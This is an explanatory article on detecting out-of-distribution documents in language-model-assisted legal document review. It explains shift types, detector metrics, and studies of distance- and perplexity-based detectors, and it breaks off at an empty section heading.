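# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs for language models used in legal and professional document review

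## What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a document under review?

Document review means reading a collection of documents to label each one or extract information from it. Lawyers do it for lawsuits, investigations and company acquisitions, and consultants do it when their conclusions rest on a client's files. A collection can contain a million items or more, so firms now use large language models, which follow written instructions and answer in text, for much of the first reading. Before relying on a model, a careful firm checks its answers on a sample. The measured accuracy holds for documents like those in the sample. Researchers call other kinds of documents out-of-distribution (OOD), and the model will usually label them as readily as any others. OOD detection means trying to find these documents in time for a person to look at them.

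### From reviewers' labels to prompts

In litigation, each side can ask the other for documents on stated subjects. American courts call this discovery, and English courts call it disclosure. A document is responsive if it falls within the other side's request. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Practice Direction 57AD, which governs disclosure in the business courts of England and Wales, requires the parties to co-operate on how they carry out disclosure, including the use of technology.

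In due-diligence review, a buyer's lawyers read the target company's contracts for terms that could affect the price, such as a customer's right to end its contract if the company changes hands, and copy those terms into a table. Consultants do similar work less formally, such as sorting a bank's customer complaints by cause or pulling cost figures out of ten years of board papers. They usually have no opposing party with a reason to contest their labels.

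In older software for this work, known as technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers labelled some documents, a statistical classifier learned which words were associated with the responsive ones, and the software ranked the rest. In a variant called continuous active learning, reviewers label the top-ranked documents and the software retrains on their decisions, repeating until few responsive documents turn up. Expert labels are expensive. *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $2 million for the lawyers' time behind CUAD, a public dataset of 9,283 labelled contract pages, each read at least four times.

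A language model can start a review without labelled examples. *Beyond the Bar*, a preprint from the software company Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data, describes a live legal matter in which GPT-4 received the review protocol, the instructions that lawyers write for human reviewers. For each document, the software sends the model a prompt of this kind with the document's text and reads a label from the reply. The prompt might summarise the dispute, define the products and dates at issue, and ask for "responsive", "marginal" or "not responsive". The reply can also include a rationale for the label. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that predictive classifiers do not supply one in privilege review.

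A recent experiment tested both methods on the same material, and its results illustrate the usual measures. The law firm Redgrave LLP used about 45,000 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. A document that merely mentioned opioids or sales did not count as responsive. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. An expert had labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive, so the collection's richness, the share of its documents that are responsive, was about 7.3%. The prompted tool found 64 of those 73, which is a recall of 87.7%. It labelled about 224 documents responsive, so its precision, the share of those that were in fact responsive, was 28.6%. It set aside the other 776, of which 9 were responsive. Lawyers often check the discarded documents separately by drawing a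 random sample from them, called an elusion sample.

Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that labelled every document "not responsive" would have been right 92.7% of the time without finding any responsive documents. Precision depends on richness. The tool wrongly marked about 17% of the non-responsive documents as responsive. If it kept both error rates in a collection with a richness of 0.6%, the median Cormack and Grossman give for topics in a 2009 evaluation of TAR, its precision would be about 3%.

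Redgrave LLP's main comparison put the older method's recall at 64.4%, but Cormack and Grossman object that junior lawyers could reject what the older method's software had found, while nobody filtered the prompted tool's results. On equal terms they found the methods comparable, and a classifier trained on 2,000 labelled documents did about as well as the prompt. The choice still matters for OOD detection because only the trained classifier comes with a list of the documents it learned from.

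### Unlike what?

*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) starts from the closed-world assumption that the examples a system trains on and those it later meets come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and labels in the same proportions. In the survey's formal definition, a system trains on documents with K known labels, then has to sort new documents into those K groups and recognise any that belong to group K+1, which covers everything else. This definition is practical for technology-assisted review (TAR) because a firm can compare any new document with the ones its lawyers labelled.

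The comparison fails for a general-purpose model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes such a model's training data as a weighted mixture of many sources, P = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + αₘPₘ, and notes that the mixture is usually opaque, so nobody can state exactly which kinds of input it covers. Researchers who need a clean test have to work around this. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, and then adds typing errors to the test stories. *OODBench* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, estimates how far its unusual images overlap with the training data of openly published models, and concludes that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of those models. Both methods need a corpus that somebody can inspect, which a law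 firm renting a commercial model does not have.

Even full disclosure of the training data would not settle whether a document is out-of-distribution. A model may have read millions of chat messages in training and still misapply a particular definition of "responsive" to them. A client's private emails are almost certainly absent from the training data, yet the model may handle them just as it handled the emails in the firm's test. The firm needs to know whether its measured error rates apply to the document under review, so the reference distribution has to be the documents in its own test.

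The characterised input distribution is the population of documents on which someone has tested a given model version, with a given prompt and for a given task, so that the error rates are known. A document is in-distribution if it comes from that population and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Zhao similarly argues that a language model benchmark defines a distribution over prompts, formats and scoring rules together, so real use can differ from the benchmark in any of them.

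Each component can change separately. "Documents" includes how software converted them to text, since a new scanning tool or a different way of splitting message threads gives the model different input from the same files. Rewriting the prompt, changing the question or upgrading the model leaves the documents unchanged, but the error rates measured on the old combination may no longer apply. Until someone tests the new combination, it has no characterised input distribution, so no one can say whether a document lies inside it. This is easy to overlook when a supplier replaces the model in a product without changing the product's name.

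Suppose a company has to review 1,000,000 documents for a lawsuit. Its lawyers test a prompt on a random sample of emails and office files, find recall and precision acceptable, and run the model over everything. The million documents include 20,000 exports from a workplace chat application, which reached the lawyers after they drew the sample, so the sample contains none of them. The 980,000 emails and office files are in-distribution and the 20,000 chat exports are OOD, regardless of how the model classifies them.

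Chance alone would hardly produce that gap. A random sample of 1,000 from the full million would have held about 20 chat exports. Even that sample would have provided little information about the chats, because at a richness of 7.3% only one or two of the 20 would be responsive. The overall figures would not give much warning afterwards either. If the chats are as rich in responsive documents as the rest, and the model has 88% recall on the rest but misses every responsive chat, recall over the whole collection is about 86%, only two points lower, even though the missed chats could include the most candid conversations in the case.

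### Kinds and degrees of unfamiliarity

The chat exports are mainly an example of covariate shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a change in the inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. A message in which an employee admits to a secret discount is responsive whether it was sent by email or chat. But the model may not label it correctly when the chat contains abbreviations, nicknames and replies to messages in another file.

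In a semantic shift, the document belongs to a category that the label scheme or instructions don't cover, which is group K+1 in the definition by Lang and colleagues. For example, a due-diligence team might have a model sort contracts into leases, supply agreements and employment contracts when the data room also contains an insurance policy. If the prompt allows only those three answers, the model will give one of them. A better model would not help much, because someone has to decide how the team should handle insurance policies.

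Real batches contain both. Most chat messages raise no new question about what counts as responsive, but a thumbs-up under a pricing proposal may. If the protocol defines responsive documents as those that "record agreement" and its drafters were thinking only of written words, reviewers may have to decide whether the thumbs-up qualifies.

Terminology varies between authors, most of all for "semantic shift." Zhao uses the term for a change in some nuisance factor that leaves the underlying task the same, which is nearly the opposite of what Lang and colleagues mean by it. Yang and colleagues also list label shift, a change in the proportions of the labels (in litigation, a change in richness), and concept shift, a change in the rule connecting documents to labels. A judge who narrows a document request halfway through a review causes a concept shift. An email that was responsive on Monday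 can then be unresponsive on Friday, and examining the email won't reveal the change.

Out-of-distribution inputs range from near-OOD, which differ slightly from the characterised input distribution, to far-OOD, which differ grossly. Yang and colleagues give examples from image recognition, where an unseen breed of dog is near for a system trained on other breeds, and a vehicle is far for one trained on animals. For a model tested on supply agreements, a distribution agreement is near because it shares most of the clauses and much of the wording, while a folder of temperature readings from a warehouse is far. There is no agreed cut-off between the two, so a claim that a detector handles "near OOD" means little unless the reader knows which documents were counted as near.

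Legal material includes many near cases. Mik observes that tax statutes, leases and criminal judgments each have their own terminology and structure, and hence their own word frequencies, so "legal documents" is too broad a description of what a firm has tested. She also expected models trained on general text to do worse on legal language, but that expectation dates from early 2024 and is of little use in judging current models. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that broad training reduces the effect of many shifts, but that performance can still drop abruptly when the language changes or the jargon becomes highly specialised.

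### Unfamiliar, wrong, difficult or invented

An OOD document is one for which nobody has measured the model's error rate. The model may still label it correctly, and may well label most of the 20,000 chat exports correctly. Errors are also common on in-distribution documents. In the opioid study, the expert disagreed with about 160 of the 224 "responsive" labels, and all of those documents came from the collection under test. Zhao frames detection as a statistical test in which the detector tries to reject the hypothesis that an input comes from the in-distribution population. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show whether the label is correct. He adds that a model that flags every unfamiliar legal question may avoid false confidence and still not be useful.

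A hard case is one on which competent people disagree. Cormack and Grossman report that the junior lawyers in the opioid study rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, while the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers considered responsive. Their overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive divided by the number that at least one does, was 0.32. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found overlaps between 0.16 and 0.35, and one expert who judged the same documents at different times had an overlap with himself of 0.60 to 0.81. Such documents can be ordinary emails, with hundreds like them in the sample. They are hard because the standard for responsiveness is vague about them, and more testing on similar emails would not make them easier. Some apparent model errors in a test are therefore disagreements about what counts as responsive,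 and the "known error rates" of a characterised input distribution are rates of disagreement with a particular reviewer.

Hallucination is a fault in what the model writes. Mik adopts a common definition of it as text that reads fluently but is factually wrong, nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. In document review, a typical example would be a rationale that quotes a sentence the email does not contain. A model can hallucinate when reviewing a familiar document, and it can also mislabel an unfamiliar one without inventing anything. Some researchers regard weak performance on OOD inputs as one cause of hallucination, but a tool that checks quotations against the source does not detect OOD documents.

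*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), interagency report 8312 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out what detection should achieve in a principle called "knowledge limits". Under this principle, a system should operate only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The report gives two examples of reaching these limits, using a program that identifies birds. Someone may show it an apple, which lies outside its domain, or a photograph too blurred for it to identify the bird, in which case its confidence in any one species should be low.

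The apple corresponds to a far-OOD document and the blurred bird roughly to a hard case. A blurred photograph is also OOD if all the program's test photographs were sharp, and a faint scan in a document review can likewise be both hard and OOD. Phillips and colleagues propose the principle for systems meant to explain their outputs. They set no threshold and prescribe no test, which leaves open how a firm would show that it had met the principle.

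### How researchers score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each document and flags it when the score passes a threshold. A firm can then pass the flagged document to a person or another system instead of accepting the model's answer, which is called deferral.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three OOD chat exports score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four in-distribution emails score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The chat scores higher in ten of the twelve possible chat-email pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less so for planning a review, where somebody has to choose one.

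FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. For the million documents, an FPR95 of 30% means that the detector misses 6,000 of the 20,000 chat exports and flags the other 14,000. It also flags 5% of the 980,000 ordinary documents, which is 49,000, so chat exports make up about 22% of the flagged documents.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and papers differ on which class they call positive. The calculation above treats in-distribution inputs as positive. Other papers treat OOD inputs as positive, so the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged by mistake. An FPR95 of 30% would then mean that only 1,000 chat exports are missed, while 294,000 ordinary documents go to a person. Anyone who uses a published FPR95 in a budget needs to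 know which convention the paper follows. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged. In a review for responsiveness, lawyers also use "false positive" to mean a non-responsive document that the model labelled responsive, regardless of whether the document was familiar to the model.

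## Which unfamiliar documents turn up, and how much accuracy do they cost?

Lawyers seldom have the whole collection when they test a prompt. A company first hands over the files of a few custodians, the employees whose records it searches, and adds others as the lawyers learn who was involved. New custodians may describe the same events in different words. A test sample from the sales team may contain "discount" hundreds of times, while the finance department books the same payments as "margin support". Files that arrive late also tend to be of different types, because phones, chat applications and retired servers take longer to collect than mailboxes.

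Documents from a foreign subsidiary are in another language and often fall under another legal system. A contract under German law, for instance, may leave out terms that the civil code supplies, so a model prompted to find an express clause can return nothing. Older documents may use forgotten product names or follow a statute that has since changed.

File formats also cause problems, because review software usually extracts the text from each file and sends only that to the model. A poor scan produces garbled words, and a photograph may produce no text at all. Converting a spreadsheet can separate a figure from its column heading. A chat message that reads "fine, do it" converts correctly but means little without the message before it. A new prompt or model version is also a shift, even when the documents stay the same.

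Several of these changes often occur together. For example, the subsidiary's files may be in Polish, scanned and ten years old. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest dividing a collection among review methods by custodian, document type, date range or data source (Journal of Technology Law & Policy, *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* issue, 2026). A team can use the same properties to compare its test sample with the collection before the model reads anything. The comparison shows how the two differ, but not how many errors the differences will cause.

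### Tobacco scans and newer documents

The fullest test on unfamiliar business documents dates from 2022 and used image classifiers that general-purpose models have since overtaken. Researchers had long tested such classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a public set of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The pages date from 2006 or earlier and fall into 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and memo. The best classifiers labelled well over 90% of the test pages correctly.

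Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, tested six of these classifiers on two new sets of documents. The first set, an example of covariate shift, held 1,002 documents from the same 16 categories, but many were newer, most had never been on paper, and almost none concerned tobacco. The second, an example of semantic shift, held 3,415 documents from outside those categories, including court documents, sheet music and timelines.

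| Classifier | Accuracy, tobacco scans | Accuracy, newer documents | AUROC, tobacco scans against other kinds | AUROC, newer documents against other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.905 | 0.668 | 0.881 | 0.649 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.900 | 0.598 | 0.849 | 0.581 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.871 | 0.602 | 0.838 | 0.592 |
| AlexNet | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.871 | 0.620 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 0.887 | 0.556 | 0.842 | 0.620 |
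| DiT | 0.933 | 0.786 | 0.894 | 0.728 |

Every classifier lost at least 14 percentage points of accuracy on the newer documents, and LayoutLMv2, the only one that also read the words on the page, lost 33. Accuracy varied widely between categories. DiT, the most accurate classifier, recognised 97% of the newer emails but only 41% of the specifications. LayoutLMv2 labelled half of the invoices as budgets.

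The lack of old scanner noise in the newer documents does not explain the drop in accuracy. Larson and colleagues added artificial scanner noise to these documents to test whether the classifiers had come to depend on the specks and blur of old scanners. Accuracy changed by less than two points for five of the classifiers and fell by eight points for DiT.

The last two columns of the table show how well each classifier's confidence in its answer separated documents in the 16 categories from documents outside them. Confidence worked fairly well when the documents in the categories were tobacco scans, but much less well when they were the newer documents. A related measure, the energy score, did little better on the newer documents, with a best AUROC of 0.753. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the newer documents, the best combination of classifier and score still accepted 84% of the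 documents outside the categories, or about 2,900 of 3,415.

The harder comparison is closer to a real review, since a new custodian's files are likely to contain both ordinary letters in a strange layout and types of document nobody planned for. A cautious firm could flag both, because it hasn't measured the model's error rate on either. But then people would have to read many letters that the model could have labelled correctly.

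An earlier experiment suggests that classifiers lose much less accuracy on unfamiliar documents when their training data is larger and more varied. In *Exploring Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classifiers*, Larson, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a small text classifier twice, once on a small set of tobacco documents and once on a large one. They tested both versions on documents from other industries written between 2010 and 2021. With the small training set, accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on résumés and from 90% to 30% on news articles. With the large one, accuracy on résumés fell only from 96% to 88%, and accuracy on forms and letters rose.

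Invoices were the exception, with accuracy falling from 81% to 69%, and then to 46% when the researchers deleted the word "invoice" from the test documents. The classifier had relied heavily on that word, which a real supplier might replace with "statement" or "amount due".

### Changes in law, period and language

In legal text, the right answer can change along with the wording. Ovcharov studied this in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), using 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from 2008 to 2026. He trained four classifiers on decisions from one period and tested them on decisions from others. Each classifier predicted from the facts of a case whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it. The score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each outcome and averages the three results on a scale from 0 to 100.

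The largest general-purpose classifier scored 68.2 on decisions from the period it was trained on, 2008 to 2013, and 41.0 on decisions made after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Across the four classifiers, the loss ranged from 11 to 27 points. The wartime cases were harder for every classifier, so unfamiliarity explains only part of the loss. When Ovcharov trained the same classifier on wartime decisions, it scored only 59.1 on other decisions from that period. So about 9 of the 27 points reflect harder cases, and the other 18 come from using old training data.

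Accuracy barely fell in the opposite direction. The classifier trained on wartime decisions scored 68.6 on pre-war ones, about the same as the classifier trained on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov suggests that new law mostly adds to old law, so recent judgments still contain the older rules. If that holds elsewhere, a system tested on recent contracts may handle old ones better than a system tested on old contracts handles recent ones. However, the evidence comes from one country in extreme circumstances, and from small classifiers that read only the first few hundred words of each case.

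Slower changes also reduce accuracy. *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), a dataset for finding precedents of the European Court of Human Rights, has test cases from 2018 to 2022. Neural search models found fewer of the cited precedents as new cases joined the pool, and their results worsened more than those of plain keyword search.

Retraining on newer material can help. Two of Ovcharov's classifiers gained 16.5 and 19 points on wartime decisions after training on the three periods in order. But *ChronosLex* (2024) tested time-ordered training on six legal datasets and found that it improved results on later documents for only three. On others, the classifiers fitted recent documents too closely.

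Scores fell more when the documents came from another country than when they came from another period. A classifier that Ovcharov trained on Ukrainian decisions for a simpler, two-outcome task scored 77.9 on Ukrainian decisions and 45.4 on Swiss ones. The Swiss decisions were in German, French and Italian, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the law.

### What general-purpose models have changed

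A general-purpose model does very well on the newer documents that the 2022 classifiers handled badly. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, Jungo and Fischer (2025) tuned an openly available Llama model that reads both images and text on only 1,600 tobacco scans. They trained one version on the correct answers (supervised fine-tuning) and another with rewards for answering correctly (reinforcement learning). The supervised version correctly labelled 94% of the 1,002 newer documents and 86% of the tobacco scans, while the reinforcement learning version correctly labelled 96% and 78%.

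So the supposedly unfamiliar documents were easier than the familiar ones. The model had probably seen many modern documents in its original training, perhaps including some of these, as Jungo and Fischer acknowledge. Larson and colleagues had also picked clear examples of each category. Even so, a change in appearance that once lowered accuracy by 15 to 33 points no longer has to lower it.

Jungo and Fischer tuned the model on ten of the categories and tested it on the other six, with all sixteen listed in the prompt. The supervised version was right 18% of the time and the reinforcement version 58%, compared with close to 90% for both on the ten training categories. When the prompt offered only the six new labels for documents from the ten old categories, the supervised version chose an offered label less than 2% of the time, because its training on the old labels overrode the instructions.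 A version trained both ways sometimes made up labels, such as "membership investment notice". Software can catch made-up labels by checking them against the list, but this check misses wrong labels that are on the list.

The supervised version's accuracy also fell when the file conversion changed, from 86% with page images to 61% with extracted text. These are weaknesses of narrowly tuned models, and a firm that only writes prompts may avoid them. But models that are only prompted have difficulty with local labeling conventions. *Zero-Shot Prompting and Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports accuracies between 69.9% and 83.4% on the tobacco scans for models with few or no training examples. In that dataset, a handwritten letter is labeled "handwritten" rather than "letter", which is not clear from the category names.

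Recent models still have trouble with jurisdiction. *CrossLex* (2026) found that models answer questions about a single legal system well, but often attach plausible conclusions to the wrong countries when given one set of facts and several legal systems. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can get it wrong while still answering fluently. Languages also have no simple ranking by accuracy, since *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes cases where accuracy was higher in another language than in English.

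All three studies test legal reasoning rather than document review. Their results may matter little for deciding whether an email mentions a price agreement, which requires little legal knowledge. They matter more in due diligence, where a model may have to determine whether a clause lets a customer end the contract. An English-language contract governed by Swiss law would be a sensible addition to the test sample.

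### One investigation, several kinds of document

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues tested Relativity's aiR for Review, a commercial tool that used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They tested it on a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. All four work at Redgrave LLP, the firm that ran the opioid study.

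Before the test, the team removed files that had no extracted text or whose text was very short or very long, about 6% of the documents. This filter was in effect a crude OOD detector. The accuracy figures therefore do not cover the removed files, which somebody still has to review in another way.

The team then tried its prompt on 50 documents. The tool classified six of them differently from the original reviewers, and senior reviewers judged the tool correct on five. It also marked eight documents as borderline, though none were responsive, apparently because it gave too much weight to certain industry terms. The team rewrote the prompt and tried 50 more documents. This time the tool differed from the reviewers on ten and was correct on only four of those. Samples of 50 are too small to show whether the new prompt was worse or the second batch was harder. After one more revision, the team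 ran the main test on 1,600 documents, mostly emails and their attachments.

Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 documents between them and found 559 responsive. The tool labelled 554 responsive and was right about 469, for a recall of 83.9% and a precision of 84.7%. (An excerpt released before publication gave recall as 89%.) The tool marked another 368 documents as borderline, and 69 of those were responsive. Counting the borderline documents as responsive raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%.

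*Beyond the Bar* reported almost the same figures for GPT-4 in a different matter, with 96% recall and 60% precision. The two matters may look different mainly because the teams used different cutoffs. Precision also depends on richness, the share of documents that are relevant, which was about 35% in the Florida sample. At the opioid study's richness of 7.3%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 45%.

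Keeling and colleagues do not give separate recall figures for emails, attachments and other types, but differences appear in a second task, in which the tool matched documents to particular issues in the subpoena. For an issue limited to 2023, the tool found all 17 relevant documents but also marked 76 others, because it did not receive the files' dates. For another issue, where most of the evidence was in spreadsheets and charts, the tool marked only 13 of the 57 documents that the original reviewers had tagged.

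The tool did worst on workpapers, a type of internal record specific to the company's industry. After a trial on a sample, the team decided that the tool was not effective enough to continue using on them. Human reviewers had seen each workpaper with its cover page and could open links to supporting documents, but the tool treated the cover page as a separate file. It also had trouble distinguishing a template's fixed wording from what an employee had filled in, and the extracted text did not show which checklist boxes were ticked.

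Models newer than GPT-4o might make better use of a badly converted spreadsheet, but no model can recover a tick that is missing from its input. Sending the model an image of the page might solve that problem. Missing ticks also limit OOD detection, because two checklists with opposite answers can produce the same text, and a detector that reads only the text will give them the same score.

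## Can distance or likelihood reveal an unfamiliar document?

Many OOD detectors for text score a document by its distance from a set of reference documents. Others use the probability that a language model assigns to the document's text. In a document review, the natural reference set is the sample on which the firm measured the review model's error rates. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on news articles, short questions and single scanned pages, so the published figures are only a rough guide to how a detector would perform on a client's files.

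### From a document to a distance

Software first splits the extracted text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. A language model passes these vectors through many layers, and each layer adjusts a token's vector according to the tokens around it. After the last layer, a document of L tokens has L vectors, h₁ to h_L, often with a thousand or more coordinates each.

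Most detectors need a single vector for the whole document. The simplest way to get one is to average the token vectors, z = (h₁ + … + h_L)/L. Another is to keep only the last token's vector, because in models that process text from left to right, it is the only one that can reflect the entire document. A third is to use an embedding model, a separate and usually smaller model trained to give similar texts similar vectors, which returns one vector per text.

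The Mahalanobis distance summarises the reference vectors by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The score is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

A deviation counts for less in a direction in which the reference documents themselves vary a lot. (Strictly, this is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.)

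Some documents are far from any average, familiar or not. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the distance from a broad background collection, such as a sample of web pages:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z),

where MD₀ uses the mean and covariance of the background. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted this score to models that write text.

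The nearest-neighbour distance, ‖z − r₍ₖ₎‖, is the distance from the new document's vector z to the vector r₍ₖ₎ of its k-th closest reference document, and computing it requires no averages. A detector can also use the cosine distance, 1 − (z·r)/(‖z‖‖r‖), where r is the vector of the most similar reference document. This distance depends on the directions of the two vectors but not their lengths.

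Two documents equally far from the mean can have different Mahalanobis scores. Suppose the reference set is four emails with the vectors (4, 3), (8, 3), (6, 2) and (6, 4). Their mean is (6, 3). The first coordinate has a variance of (4 + 4)/4 = 2, the second has a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and the two do not vary together. A new email has the vector (9, 3) and a chat export has (6, 6), so both are three units from the mean. The Mahalanobis score divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, which gives 9/2 = 4.5 for the email and 9/0.5 = 18 for the chat.

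For the relative score, suppose the background has a mean of (5, 5) and a variance of 4 in each dimension. The email's background distance is (16 + 4)/4 = 5, and the chat's is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The email's closest neighbour is (8, 3), and the chat's is (6, 4). The email points in exactly the same direction as (6, 2), because (9, 3) is 1.5 times that vector. The chat's closest match in direction is (4, 3).

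| Score | New email (9, 3) | Chat export (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 4.5 | 18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.5 | 17.5 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.010 |

All four scores rank the chat export as the more unusual document, but they can disagree about other documents. A document at (12, 4) would have a cosine distance of 0, because it is twice (6, 2), but a Mahalanobis score of 20, which is higher than the chat's.

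### Which distance suits a mixed collection?

The Mahalanobis distance treats the reference documents as one cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) illustrates how this fails in text generation, where the reference vectors form several clusters. A litigation sample is likely to form several clusters too, with emails in one region and spreadsheets in another. If half the sample lies around (0, 0) and half around (10, 0), a document at (5, 0) is exactly at the mean, so its distance is zero even though nothing in the sample resembles it.

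In text classification, researchers reduce this problem by fitting a separate mean for each label. That helps less in a responsiveness review, because "not responsive" covers every file type. Nearest-neighbour distance works better with several clusters, but its result depends on k. With k = 1, a single chat export in the sample can make thousands of other chats look familiar, although we learn almost nothing from one document about the model's error rate on chats. With k = 10, a new chat needs ten similar documents in the sample to score as familiar.

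A covariance matrix for vectors with 1,024 coordinates has 524,800 separate entries, too many to determine from a sample of 1,000 documents. A matrix estimated from that sample has no inverse unless the software simplifies it.

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) gave a model only one example per category. Mahalanobis distance then did no better than guessing in any of four tests, while cosine distance reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

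The main experiment used the last token's vector from the 2023 LLaMA models, without fine-tuning them on the task. These models have 7 to 65 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. When the OOD texts came from a different dataset, such as film reviews among newsgroup posts, both distances reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 with every model.

The harder test used only banking questions, of the kind customers might put to an automated assistant. Half of the question types were in-distribution and the other half were OOD. Cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.89 with the smallest model and 0.96 with the largest, but the difference in errors was larger. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar questions, 59% of the unfamiliar ones were also accepted with the smallest model and 20% with the largest. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the familiar questions reduced that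 59% to 15%.

These results suggest that larger models produce vectors that separate near-OOD texts better. They do not show that the improvement carries over to contracts, because each test question was only one sentence long and covered a single subject.

### Why low probability is a poor sign

Likelihood-based detectors use the model's predictions instead of its vectors. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the likelihood of a text is the product of these probabilities:

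p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, exp(−(1/T) log p(x)), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to document x and T is the number of tokens in it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as if 20 tokens were equally likely at each step.

A low likelihood or high perplexity may signal an unfamiliar document, because such a document should be hard to predict. But likelihood also falls as a text gets longer, whatever its subject, because each additional token multiplies it by a number below 1.

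*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used long newsgroup posts as the in-distribution texts and short extracts from film reviews as the out-of-distribution ones. The raw likelihood from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008, which means that in almost every pair, the model gave the film review extract a higher likelihood than the newsgroup post.

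Perplexity removes the direct effect of length, but a predictable text isn't necessarily a familiar one. An insurance policy full of standard clauses is easy to predict even if the firm's sample contained no insurance documents. Surnames, part numbers and office abbreviations make an email hard to predict, even if the sample contained hundreds of similar emails.

Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with distance in an early test. They used PEGASUS, a summarising model fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and fitted the in-distribution mean and covariance to 10,000 of those articles. The OOD texts were articles from other publishers (near-OOD) and Reddit stories and chat dialogues (far-OOD). The researchers measured perplexity on the model's summary. Distance can be calculated from the vector of either the article or the summary.

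| Score (AUROC) | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publications | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Trained classifier, article | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

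On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity did worse than guessing. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", which suggests that perplexity failed partly because a stock phrase can be highly predictable but useless as a summary. The classifier in the last row is a simple statistical model that Ren and colleagues trained to tell BBC articles from general web pages. It needs a background collection, but no examples of the particular OOD texts.

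Perplexity was still useful for judging summaries of familiar articles. People rated 100 summaries from each of four datasets. Ren and colleagues then calculated how well each measure matched the ratings, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. On the familiar BBC articles, perplexity had a τ of 0.256. The summary's relative Mahalanobis distance had a τ of only 0.053, so it gave almost no information about which summaries were good. With all four datasets mixed, distance did better than perplexity, with 0.385 against 0.300, and combining the two gave 0.415.

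In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues tested nine scores on a set of legal sentences, using an English–French translation model. None of the scores identified the sentences as OOD, and the highest AUROC was 0.51. The sentences shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the model's translations of them were among its best, so missing the shift did little harm. Shared vocabulary is less reassuring in contract review, because two contracts can use nearly the same words but give a termination right to opposite parties.

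### Comparing two models' predictions

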